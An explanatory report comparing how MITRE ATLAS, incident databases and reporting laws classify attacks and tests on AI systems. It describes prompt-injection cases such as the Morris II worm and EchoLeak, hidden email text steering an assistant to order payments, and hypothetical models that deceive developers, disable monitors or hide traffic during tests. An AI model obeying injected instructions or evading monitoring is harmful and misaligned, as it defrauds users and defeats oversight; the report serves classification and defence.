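The label for techniques is newer. In September 2025, with version 5.0.0 of the ATLAS data, MITRE began grading each technique by the evidence behind its use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three grades of technique maturity:

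- Feasible: someone has shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: the technique has proved effective in a red-team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- Realized: a threat actor has used the technique in a real-world incident targeting an AI-enabled system.

Prompt injection by email shows how evidence can move a technique up this scale. A tutorial from BUBT, a university in Bangladesh, describes Morris II, which researchers built, as a proof-of-concept worm targeting AI email assistants. The attacker hides an instruction in material that the assistant will later retrieve. A research result like this supports "feasible". EchoLeak supports "demonstrated" because it worked against Copilot, a real product. The fraudulent emails that Barracuda found came from real attackers, so they support "realized" if an attempted attack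 counts. MITRE's definition requires a real-world incident but doesn't specify that the attack must succeed. These gradings only apply the definitions to known cases, and MITRE's own entries may divide the technique differently.

The grades measure recorded evidence of a technique's use, not its difficulty. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for release 2026.07, includes techniques for researching a target before attacking it. MITRE grades searching journals and conference proceedings as "feasible", but searching preprint repositories, where researchers post papers before peer review, as "demonstrated". Attackers can surely read journals too, so the grades probably differ because MITRE has a case in which attackers used preprints and none in which they used journals. Reading a journal article leaves no trace on the victim's systems, so this technique could stay at "feasible" for years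 even if every attacker used it.

A technique can have a higher grade than one of its sub-techniques. "Acquire Public AI Artifacts", which covers collecting models, data and software that could help in an attack, is graded "realized", but its sub-technique for datasets is only "demonstrated". Anyone who applies the technique's grade to datasets is claiming a hostile use that MITRE has not recorded.

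The grades limit the problem of circular evidence. A technique stays at "demonstrated" however many exercises use it, and moves up to "realized" only when a threat actor uses it. One such use is enough, so a "realized" technique isn't necessarily widespread. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that lets visitors to the ATLAS website sort emerging threats from mature ones by grade. The filter applies to techniques, so it doesn't separate hostile case studies from exercises, which can also use "realized" techniques.

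### Two incidents and a research scenario

ShadowRay is an incident by any of the criteria in the previous section. Ray accepts jobs (programs to run) through its Jobs API, which did not check whether the sender was authorised to submit them. As Colter and colleagues explain, the attackers could therefore run arbitrary jobs on other people's production clusters. ShadowRay is less typical as an attack on AI, because a missing authorisation check is an ordinary software flaw and the attackers did not need to fool a model.

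The tax-authority fraud depended on fooling a model. MITRE's factsheet attributes losses of over $77 million to an attack on a facial recognition system that a foreign tax authority used. The ATLAS record, "Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System", describes two people in China who bought photographs of faces and turned them into video. They used modified phones to feed the video to the system in place of a live camera picture. Once the system had accepted them as other people, they used a shell company to send false invoices through the tax system.

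Both cases are incidents under ATLAS's definition, but they need different fixes. A company worried about ShadowRay needs to control who can reach its computing clusters, while a tax office needs a better way to tell a live face from a recording. The dollar figures also aren't comparable. The almost $1 billion for ShadowRay is an estimate of what the hijacked machines and computing time would cost, while the $77 million was lost to fraud.

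Trend Micro calls its case study (AML.CS0028 in ATLAS) the first in the catalogue to document an attack path through cloud and container infrastructure. Trend Micro's researchers found private registries, where companies store their containers, left open to the internet. Some held AI models, and many accepted uploads as well as downloads. An attacker could have replaced a model with a tampered copy, which the registry owner's servers would then have fetched and run.

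The open registries were real and put their owners at risk regardless of Trend Micro's research, but the tampering is hypothetical. Of the two available types, "exercise" fits better than "incident", though it wrongly implies that the owners had consented. "Uninvited research, followed by a hypothetical attack" would be more accurate. The case provides no evidence that a criminal has ever tried this, but it is still useful to defenders, who can check whether outsiders can write to their company's registry.

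### How many of the cases are incidents?

The collection has grown quickly. MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website in June 2021 with 13 case studies. Trend Micro reported 31 when it announced its own contribution, and MITRE reported 33 for version 5.0.0 in September 2025. CyberDefenders gives 57 for release 2026.05. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security certification body EC-Council, gives 68 in one copy and 57 in another.

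None of these totals separates incidents from exercises, so they don't show how many attacks had a victim. Finding that number requires counting the case studies of each type in a particular release of the data file. The count is only meaningful with the release number attached, because MITRE now publishes updates monthly.

The growth doesn't measure a rise in attacks either, because the total could have risen through collection efforts alone. Cunningham and Dotter report that a single MITRE project with industry partners helped produce more than 20 new case studies. The project also made it easier for outsiders to submit cases.

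### Is "real-world case studies" false?

EC-Council describes the whole collection as "real-world case studies", a phrase common in guides to ATLAS, and MITRE uses "real-world reported case studies" in its factsheet. The phrase is ambiguous rather than false. The exercises really took place, often on real products, but a reader who doesn't know that the collection admits exercises will probably assume that the attackers were real too, and a good description shouldn't depend on readers knowing this.

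*MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI, describes the case studies as documenting "real-world attacks". Colter and colleagues use the same words for the cases that are not red-team exercises, so by MITRE's own terms the description is wrong for the collection as a whole.

CyberDefenders calls the case studies "real attacks on real systems, not hypotheticals" in a guide that opens with Microsoft's internal exercise. This is wrong for AML.CS0028, in which the most damaging step is hypothetical. It is more defensible for the Microsoft exercise, since the company's red team did attack a real system.

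The BUBT tutorial, which describes its examples as "grounded in real incidents", makes a plainer error by putting Morris II under the heading "Real-World Case" and then immediately calling it a proof of concept. EC-Council makes a similar mistake when it describes all 178 techniques as "used by attackers to compromise AI systems". MITRE grades some of them "feasible", which means it has evidence for them only from research.

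The ambiguity can also weaken an argument. TechTalks' *The security threat of adversarial machine learning is real* (2020) argues against the belief that attacks on machine learning happen only in laboratories. It cites the matrix's case studies as showing that attackers can compromise production systems and have done so, and gives Microsoft's exercise as its example. The exercise does refute that belief, because its target was a live service, but it doesn't show that anyone hostile had attacked such a service. The article could have cited Tay to show that.

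*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* describes the content of ATLAS briefly and accurately as coming from "real cases and red-team demos".

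## Incident databases and how they treat tests and demonstrations

A convincing demonstration can earn a place in ATLAS without harming anyone, but incident databases start from harm, and most demonstrations cause none. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, has detailed rules for deciding what to do with them. In version 2 of its guide, dated 1 October 2026, Atherton and McGregor give editors five questions to answer before creating an incident record:

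1. Is there a specific event? A single occurrence or a traceable series will do, but a general risk or trend will not.
2. Is there an identifiable AI system? Editors don't need to know the exact model.
3. Did the AI system help to cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near harm, to some identifiable party? Ordinary inconvenience is not enough.
5. Is the evidence adequate? At least one source has to support the essential facts.

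For the third question, editors consider whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system need not be the only cause. But if a company's AI programme exposes employees' data through a failure of ordinary access controls, the database excludes the event because AI was the programme's purpose but played no part in the exposure. By that reasoning, the ShadowRay attacks, which ATLAS counts as an incident, would be hard to admit because they did not depend on faulty model behaviour.

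None of the five questions concerns permission or purpose. An authorised test can therefore become an incident if it hurts an outsider, which matters for the 2026 evaluations that reached other companies' systems. Likewise, a criminal's attack is not an incident if it never endangers anyone.

Atherton and McGregor also list material that editors should normally leave out of the incident collection, including thought experiments, model errors that stay inside testing, and proof-of-concept security demonstrations "without exploitation-related harm or credible external near harm". A demonstration can still qualify if it led to a concrete event that passes the causation and harm tests. OpenAI's staged resignation letter does not qualify because nobody lost a job. The demonstration would have become an incident if the letter had gone to a real chief executive who acted on it.

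A demonstration that does not qualify as an incident can still enter the database as an "issue". The guide gives the example of a paper showing that a class of models is vulnerable to a theoretical attack.

### Why the database created "issues"

The database opened to the public in November 2020 with incidents as its only category. Two years later it held more than 300 incidents, and its review queue had filled with reports that described a danger but no harm. The editors could reject these reports or stretch the definition of an incident. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed a second category, defined as an alleged harm by an AI system "that has yet to occur or be detected".

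One of their examples is facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. The database had received at least nine reports about these systems, but none identified a Palestinian whom the software had mistaken for someone else. The editors could have treated the surveillance itself as the harm, but then they would have had to answer the objection that human guards would cause similar harm without the software. By classifying the reports as issues, they could add them to the database without first settling that argument.

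McGregor and colleagues included a security example in the post announcing the change. Researchers had altered street signs so that machine-learning systems misread them. The editors did not count this as an incident because nobody had yet exploited the vulnerability.

The new category was modeled on practices in software security and aviation. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system gives each known security flaw in conventional software a standard identifier, so that people can fix the flaw before it exposes anyone's data. American aviation separates accidents, which operators must always report, from less serious incidents, which they usually report voluntarily. McGregor and colleagues thought a second tier would also help if governments began to punish companies for hiding AI incidents. A company could disclose an event promptly, perhaps in exchange for a waiver of penalties,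 and leave its classification until later.

The words "or be detected" matter for attacks meant to go unnoticed. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, is an issue under these rules because it has no known victim. Calling it an issue allows for a theft that nobody noticed, which the label "no harm" would rule out.

In 2022, the choice between the two categories usually depended on whether someone alleged an incident. This is risky when a headline contains a stronger allegation than its article, as SecurityWeek's headline on EchoLeak did. Atherton and McGregor now tell editors never to classify a report based on its source's headline or rhetoric without independent review.

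### When a vulnerability becomes an incident

The guide gives three ways for a vulnerability to become an incident:

- Attackers use it.
- It puts a real target into a chain of events that could credibly have ended in harm.
- The AI system's unsafe authority leads to actual unauthorised access, disclosure, manipulation or control.

The last of these does not require a malicious attacker. Suppose a researcher finds that an email assistant will hand over messages to anyone who sends it the right hidden text. If she demonstrates this vulnerability on her own test account, the database files an issue. But if she reads a stranger's mail to prove it, she has gained unauthorised access, and the database records the stranger's loss of privacy as a harm even though she meant well.

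Under the guide, a failed attack can also qualify if it was a near harm, which requires that something outside the system prevented the harm. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously. If a nearby worker cuts the power, the event is a near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually isn't, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm.

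There is a good reason for the rule. Email filters block malicious messages all day, and a database that counted each success as a near harm would fill up with evidence that filters work. The difficulty lies in deciding where the system ends. The guide's definition of an AI system can include human operators and organisational workflows as well as software. Consider a thief who sends hidden instructions to a company's email assistant, telling it to arrange a payment to his account:

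- The assistant's own filter recognises the hidden text and ignores it. A built-in safeguard worked, so this is not normally a near harm.
- The assistant prepares the payment, and the company's accountant, who must approve every payment it prepares, refuses. If the accountant is part of the workflow, this is another built-in safeguard. If she is a bystander who happened to look, it is a near harm.
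- The assistant sends the payment order, and an employee at the bank stops it. The bank is outside the system, so this is a near harm.

If thieves attack two companies equally often and in the same way, the one with safeguards inside its workflow will produce fewer near harms than the one that relies on its bank to stop the theft. This is reasonable for a database of harm, but the database leaves out many failed attempts, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to know how often criminals try. For example, the fraudulent emails that Barracuda found would not count as near harms if every assistant ignored them.

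The guide is slightly inconsistent about near harms. Its passage on security says that one can also result from a "failed step", which might seem to include the assistant's refusal to obey, but the general definition requires something independent of the system. A mistake by the thief, such as mistyping his own account number, would fit both passages. That is probably the better reading of "failed step", because the security passage also warns editors not to treat every blocked probe as a near harm.

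### How CSET recorded tests

The database includes some tests among its incidents, and one set of annotations marks them. These annotations use a taxonomy that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, developed to describe the incidents in more detail. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) counted 214 incidents with CSET annotations, out of more than 750 in the database.

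The taxonomy is based on a framework from *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023). The framework distinguishes a "harm event", in which harm definitely occurred, from a "harm issue", in which harm did not occur but reasonably could have. Problems that developers find in testing are harm issues, and the paper gives the example of self-driving cars that have difficulty detecting lanes and obstacles in snow.

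CSET defines a "near-miss" as a harm issue in which only randomness, luck or "atypical intervention" prevented the harm. A self-driving car that runs a red light is a near-miss if a pedestrian has to jump out of its way, but an ordinary harm issue if the junction is empty, since nobody was in imminent danger. The AI Incident Database is less strict in practice. Paeth and colleagues cite its record of Uber's autonomous cars running red lights as an example of near harm, while under CSET's rule the classification would depend on whether anyone was crossing at the time.

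Four of the questions annotators answered about each event concern tests and demonstrations. Together they cover every combination of who ran the test (either developers, producers or researchers, or users) and whether the conditions were controlled or operational. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page gives isolated computers, regulatory sandboxes and tracks for autonomous vehicles as examples of controlled conditions. Operational conditions closely represent real use, and tests there typically carry more risk of harm.

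The distinction is useful because tests can cause real harm. In 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing on public roads in Arizona struck and killed a pedestrian. Hoffmann and Frase count the collision as an AI harm because the car's model struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians. In CSET's terms, it was a developer's test in operational conditions, so excluding all tests from the data would also exclude this death.

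The four questions are less suited to security research. None of them covers whether the system's owner gave permission, so the answers can be identical for an invited tester and an uninvited one. It is also unclear how to classify an outside researcher who signs up for a commercial product like any other customer, because she is both a researcher and a user, and those descriptions lead to different fields.

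### A faulty definition

The published definition of one of these fields contains an error that could affect the data. In a July 2025 copy of the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, the field is for tests by developers, producers or researchers in operational conditions. Under its definition, annotators should answer "Yes" if the test took place in controlled conditions, but also "No" if the conditions were "controlled or non-operational". They should answer "Maybe" in any case that neither rule covers.

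Read literally, these rules give the wrong answer for both kinds of test:

| Developer's test | "Yes" rule | "No" rule | Literal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a laboratory | Applies | Applies | Contradictory |
| On a public road | Does not apply | Does not apply | "Maybe" |

The "Yes" clause is identical to the one for the controlled field, so somebody probably copied it and forgot to change the last words. The field for users' tests in controlled conditions also has a mistake, because its "No" rule covers "controlled or non-controlled conditions", which includes every test. The AI Incident Database's *csetv1 annotator 3* page has the same wording for that field. Both developer fields also name researchers in the question but journalists in the "Yes" clause.

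The August 2026 version of the charts page describes the operational field correctly, but it doesn't reprint the "Yes" and "No" rules, so readers can't tell from it whether anyone has corrected them. The taxonomy is still used to browse the data, and the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* page still included it among the applied taxonomies in September 2026.

The error's effect on the data depends on which text the annotators followed. The data may be fine if they relied on the question, which is clearly worded, or on their separate guide of definitions and examples, which may have had the right wording. But if they followed the published "Yes" clause, they would have recorded laboratory tests as operational and answered "Maybe" for tests on public roads. A researcher who then selected every operational test would get the safer events and miss the more dangerous ones, including any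 like the Arizona collision.

The error could also have affected another field, which records whether harm was to be expected in the incident's setting. Annotators based that judgement on their answers to eight questions about the setting, including the four about tests.

CSET's quality control would catch only some of these mistakes. Two annotators classified each incident independently, and others reviewed their work. Comparing the two classifications exposes differences in how the annotators read the rule, but not a mistake they both make by reading it literally. Paeth and colleagues report that the questions about conditions reduced variation between annotators but did not eliminate it.

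Anyone using the data can check for the problem. An incident marked "Yes" for both controlled and operational testing by developers is suspicious, because a single test would rarely be both. A "Maybe" is also suspicious if the event plainly happened on a public road. Only a few hundred incidents are annotated, so a researcher could reread the reports behind every apparent test in a day or two.

### The OECD, MITRE and AVID

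The OECD's 2024 definitions divide events by whether harm resulted. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, for example to someone's health, rights or property. An AI hazard is an event in which it could plausibly lead to an incident. A successful demonstration of an attack on a real product fits the definition of a hazard, and the entry on OpenAI's browser agent in the OECD's monitor has that label.

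Under the OECD's wording, an event that could have led to harm but did not is a hazard. The AI Incident Database counts such near harms as incidents, so renaming its "issue" category "hazard" would not be enough to align the two schemes. The database's editors have treated the two terms as equivalent. Paeth and colleagues expected "hazard" to become the dominant term and planned to harmonise their issues with the OECD's hazards, but two years later the guide still uses "issue" as its category.

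The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework gives countries a shared list of things to record about an incident, such as the system involved and the kind of harm, so that one country's reports make sense in another. The reports still won't be comparable if one country counts near harms as incidents and another leaves them out.

MITRE's AI Incident Sharing portal lets trusted contributors exchange anonymised data to warn defenders quickly. For that purpose, an attack that nearly succeeded is as relevant as a successful one. Laboratory demonstrations belong elsewhere, for instance among the exercises in ATLAS, because they are not incidents on operational systems.

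The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is organised around weaknesses. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) describes about 40 entries, some covering general ways AI systems fail and others reporting specific failures. AVID sorts them into security, ethics and performance. A weakness exists whether or not anyone has exploited it, so a demonstration is good evidence for an entry. For example, AVID has a record of Microsoft's exercise on its own Azure service.

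Despite this, AVID often appears in lists of incident databases. *AI Incident Collection*, by Frase and Dixon, names it as one of the four main ones in the United States. That list works as a guide to where information is, but adding up the entries in all four databases would not give a count of incidents, because some of AVID's entries have no victim.

### One attack in five schemes

The differences are easiest to see in an invented case. A researcher opens a test account with a commercial email assistant and sends herself a message containing hidden instructions. The assistant follows them and drafts a payment to an account she named, but no money is transferred. She then publishes her method.

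Some months later, a thief sends a similar message to a company that uses the same assistant, which has permission to send payment orders. The assistant orders a £40,000 payment to the thief. An employee at the bank finds the new account suspicious, calls the company and stops the payment. A newspaper reports the attempt.

| Scheme | The researcher's demonstration | The thief's attempt | What decides the label |
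|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Issue | Incident | Whether there was harm, or a near harm that something outside the system prevented |
| CSET framework | Harm issue | Harm issue, and possibly a near-miss | Whether harm occurred and, if not, how close it came |
| OECD definitions | Hazard | Probably a hazard | Whether harm resulted |
| MITRE's sharing portal | Not eligible | Eligible if a contributor submits it | Whether it was a real incident on an operational system |
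| AVID | Evidence of a vulnerability | Further evidence of the same vulnerability | Whether the AI system has the weakness |

These labels are based on each scheme's published rules, and an individual editor might decide differently. None of the schemes classifies the researcher's work as an incident. Three file it under potential harm, MITRE's portal leaves it out, and AVID records it for what it reveals about the assistant.

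The thief's attempt is classified differently under the AI Incident Database's rules and the OECD's definitions, mainly because no money was lost. The database has two grounds for admitting it. The attempt was a near harm because the bank's employee was outside the system, and an attacker used the weakness to make the assistant act without authority. Under the OECD's definitions, the stopped payment is only a hazard unless an editor identifies some other harm. If the assistant had also sent the thief confidential letters, for example, the company would have suffered a real loss, and the event would be an incident under both schemes.

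CSET's classification depends on whether the bank's intervention was routine. If the bank telephones about every large payment to a new account, the attempt may be an ordinary harm issue, but if the employee acted on a hunch, it was a near-miss. How often the bank intervenes doesn't affect the AI Incident Database's classification, because that database's rule concerns where the intervention came from.

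CSET's taxonomy would also treat the money and the letters differently. Financial loss is a tangible harm, and for tangible harms annotators separated events from near-misses. Privacy was not among the three kinds of intangible harm that Hoffmann and Frase selected for the annotations. The harm fields could therefore record less about a theft of only private letters than about a near-theft of £40,000.

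Some of the differences come from who supplies the information. The AI Incident Database depends on public sources, so without the newspaper's report it would have no record of the thief. The company itself could report him to MITRE's portal and include technical details that no newspaper would have. According to Frase and Dixon, reports by journalists and other outsiders seldom explain the root cause, while organisations that report voluntarily may leave things out in their own interest. Atherton and McGregor therefore warn that a lack of records does not show that a sector or country has had no incidents.

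If the bank had let the payment through, most of the disagreement would disappear. The theft would be an incident for the AI Incident Database and the OECD, a harm event for CSET, and a suitable submission to MITRE. Only AVID would treat the case much as before, because the assistant's weakness would be the same.

Because databases treat near harms differently, their totals can differ considerably. Suppose twelve unconnected thieves try the method in one year, banks stop ten of the payments, and newspapers cover every case. The AI Incident Database could record twelve incidents. Under the OECD's definitions, there would be two incidents and ten hazards, and AVID could record all twelve attempts under a single vulnerability.

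## Legal duties to report and their exceptions for testing

Under a reporting law, how an event is classified can determine whether a company must report it to the government, how soon, and to which office. A misclassification therefore matters more than it would in an incident database, where it would make the totals slightly wrong. The main laws for attacks involving AI are two American state laws on the most powerful models, the European Union's AI Act, and a US federal law on critical infrastructure that has yet to take effect. Each makes some allowance for tests, but the allowances differ.

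### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as its starting date. It applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report every "critical safety incident". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, lists four kinds:

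- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk and "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

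A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evade its developer's control.

Only the item on deception has an exception for testing. Developers sometimes test whether a model will disable its monitor by giving it a task it can't complete any other way. If the model disables the monitor during such a test, the developer doesn't have to report it. The exception doesn't apply if the model does this while helping an employee write software.

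The exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception. If a model deceives its developer during an evaluation of its chemistry knowledge, the incident could be reportable. But the law doesn't specify who decides what an evaluation was designed to elicit, and it doesn't require the developer to write this down beforehand.

The thresholds for harm exclude far more events than the testing exception does. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, late amendments limited the items on stolen weights and loss of control to events that cause death or bodily injury. Stealing a frontier model's weights without hurting anyone is therefore not a critical safety incident under the first item, even though the theft is clearly not a test. An analysis by the California Assembly (2025) describes the bill's approach as "very light-touch".

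A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The duty also covers unreleased models. Giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation does not count as "deploying" it, so the developer needn't publish a transparency report first. It must still report any critical safety incident that results from the evaluation.

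### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but the state already planned to rewrite much of it to match California's law. The rewrite, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definition of a critical safety incident, including the exception for evaluations. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

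New York's law differs from California's mainly in its deadline. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same rule in the final law. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), California requires a report only when an incident has definitely taken place.

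Suppose a developer finds logs on 1 March 2027 that give it good reason to believe its model deceived it in a reportable way, and confirms this on 15 March. New York's reporting deadline would be 4 March, while California's, on Route Fifty's reading, would be 30 March.

Reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, but exempts the state's accredited universities when doing academic research. A company running the same experiment is not exempt. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first failure to report, and up to $3 million for later violations.

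### The European Union's AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. High-risk systems include many of those that employers use to choose between job applicants. *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires providers of high-risk systems to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the member state where the incident occurred.

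A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it has established that the AI system caused the incident, or probably did, and within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Deadlines are shorter for the most serious cases, including two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says one aim of reporting is to give authorities early warning of harmful patterns. That is a reason to report doubtful cases, but DLA Piper (2025) notes broad industry criticism that key terms in the definition are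 vague.

The EU AI Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a system or model goes on the market or into service. AGORA's copy of the Act shows that this exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. For many high-risk systems, the Act permits such tests under a written plan that describes their aims, methods, duration, and the places and people involved. Under the rule reproduced in Cyberday's *Article 60.7*, the provider must report any serious incident during these tests, and must immediately reduce the danger, suspend the test until it has done so, or end the test.

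Under the AI Act, an event can be both part of a real-world test and a serious incident. If a company tests a recruitment system on real applicants and one of them is seriously harmed, the company must report the harm even though the system is experimental.

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It is less clear whether Article 73 is postponed too. The article is a separate provision, but providers can hardly report on high-risk systems before the rules that identify them apply.

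Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. These duties have applied since August 2025. The article has no testing exception of its own, so a provider would have to rely on the general exclusion for work before release.

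The Commission's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Act's own definition of a serious incident doesn't list cybersecurity breaches, so an intrusion that injures nobody and breaks nothing could be reportable under the Code even if it might not be under the Act.

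### The US law on critical infrastructure

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require certain companies in 16 sectors, including energy, health care and transport, to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA. The law is not specific to AI. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, a company must report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

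CIRCIA defines a cyber incident more narrowly than the general federal definition does. The U.S. Code excludes from CIRCIA's definition events that imminently but not actually jeopardise information or a system. The wording in National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) also lacks the general definition's violation condition, so a tester with lawful authority who breaks a password policy would not cause a reportable incident.

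Congress also told CISA to exclude anything that someone does in good faith because a system's owner or operator specifically asked for it. CISA explained how it understood this in its proposed rule of April 2024:

- An authorised penetration test that accidentally causes real damage is excluded.
- So is an outage that a contractor causes by misconfiguring a client's device, if the contractor was acting within its contract.
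- Research under a bug bounty programme is excluded only if the programme or other permission existed before the researcher discovered the incident.
- If a company shuts down part of its own network to contain a ransomware attack, the exclusion does not apply, because a hostile act made the shutdown necessary.

Under CISA's proposal, if a cloud provider authorises a test of its own systems and the test goes wrong and disables software that a customer needs for its main operations, neither company has to report the outage. This applies even though the customer never agreed to the test. The provider's permission therefore removes the customer's duty to report, which conflicts with the view that an event can be an exercise for one party and an incident for another.

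None of this is in force yet. The statute gave CISA until October 2025, 18 months after its proposal, to issue a final rule. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026 and it was still under review on 11 November. National Law Review expects it to take effect in early 2027. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) warns that the final version could materially change the scope of the duties, so CISA's examples may not remain in it.

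### The duties side by side

| Law and status | Trigger | Exception for testing | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incident | Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases |
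| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same definition as SB 53 | Same, plus academic research at New York universities | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours as in SB 53 | Office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases |
| AI Act, Article 73, start date unclear after the postponement | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Testing before release, but not in real-world conditions | At most 15 days, with shorter limits for the gravest cases | National market surveillance authority |
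| AI Act, Article 55, since August 2025 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The same general exclusion | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| CIRCIA, not yet in effect | Substantial cyber incident at a covered company | Good-faith events that the system's owner or operator requested | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours after a ransom payment | CISA |

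### One escaped test under each law

Suppose a developer hires a contractor in March 2027 to test whether its newest model, still unreleased, can break into a simulated corporate network. The contractor misconfigures the network, leaving it connected to the internet. The model breaks into the server of an uninvolved freight company and copies 4,000 customer records. Nobody is hurt, and the freight company spends $200,000 on repairs. The developer operates in California and New York and plans to sell the model in Europe, where some of the freight company's customers live. This example is invented to show how each law applies, but tests did reach real companies in 2026.

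The developer probably has nothing to report under California's SB 53. Nobody stole the weights or was injured, and the damage would have to be 5,000 times larger to exceed $1 billion. This result does not depend on the evaluation exception. The contractor has no duty of its own unless it is also a frontier developer. The freight company has no duty either, but it could try to file a report, since members of the public may report critical safety incidents.

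The answer could change if the logs show that the model hid its internet traffic from whoever was monitoring the test. The developer would then have to decide whether this shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and the text leaves three other points open:

- The test was designed to elicit hacking. The more natural reading is that "this behavior" means deceiving the developer, so the exception would not apply. A developer could argue that any realistic hacking test invites a model to hide its tracks.
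- The model was no longer inside the test network when it reached the freight company. The law doesn't explain whether the "context of an evaluation" ends there.
- The definition requires deception of the developer, but the contractor was doing the monitoring. A court might treat the contractor as acting for the developer, or might not.

Using a contractor also complicates the deadline. If the contractor notices the deception on 1 March and tells the developer on 20 March, the 15 days may start on either date, depending on whether the contractor's knowledge counts as the developer's. A sensible contract would require the contractor to tell the developer within hours.

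**New York** uses the same definition, so the result is the same and the same doubts about deception apply. If the event is reportable, the developer must report it within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that it occurred, which may be before it has determined whether the exception applies.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act probably doesn't apply, because a general-purpose model in a hacking test is not normally a high-risk system. Whether Article 55 applies is less clear. The model is unreleased, which favours the Act's general exclusion for testing, but the test reached a real company's server, and the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act's rules for real-world tests describe a planned test, with a document setting out its place and duration. A developer could therefore argue that an accidental escape doesn't count as a real-world test and that the exclusion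 still applies, though it would be odd for a developer to benefit from a configuration error.

If Article 55 does apply, the copied records may amount to a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, since data protection is a fundamental right under EU law. A developer that has signed the Code should also consider its five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The contractor and the freight company have no reporting duty under the AI Act here. But EU data protection law still applies, and under it the freight company would normally have 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify a data protection authority.

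Under CIRCIA, the freight company may have to report to CISA if the final rule is in effect, because transport is a covered sector. This depends on the company's size and on whether losing 4,000 records is a "substantial" loss of confidentiality. CISA's examples of likely reportable incidents include intentional, unauthorised copying of sensitive data, but a model's action on a mistaken target may or may not count as "intentional". The developer and the contractor probably have no duty to report, because a company must report only incidents that affect it seriously enough.

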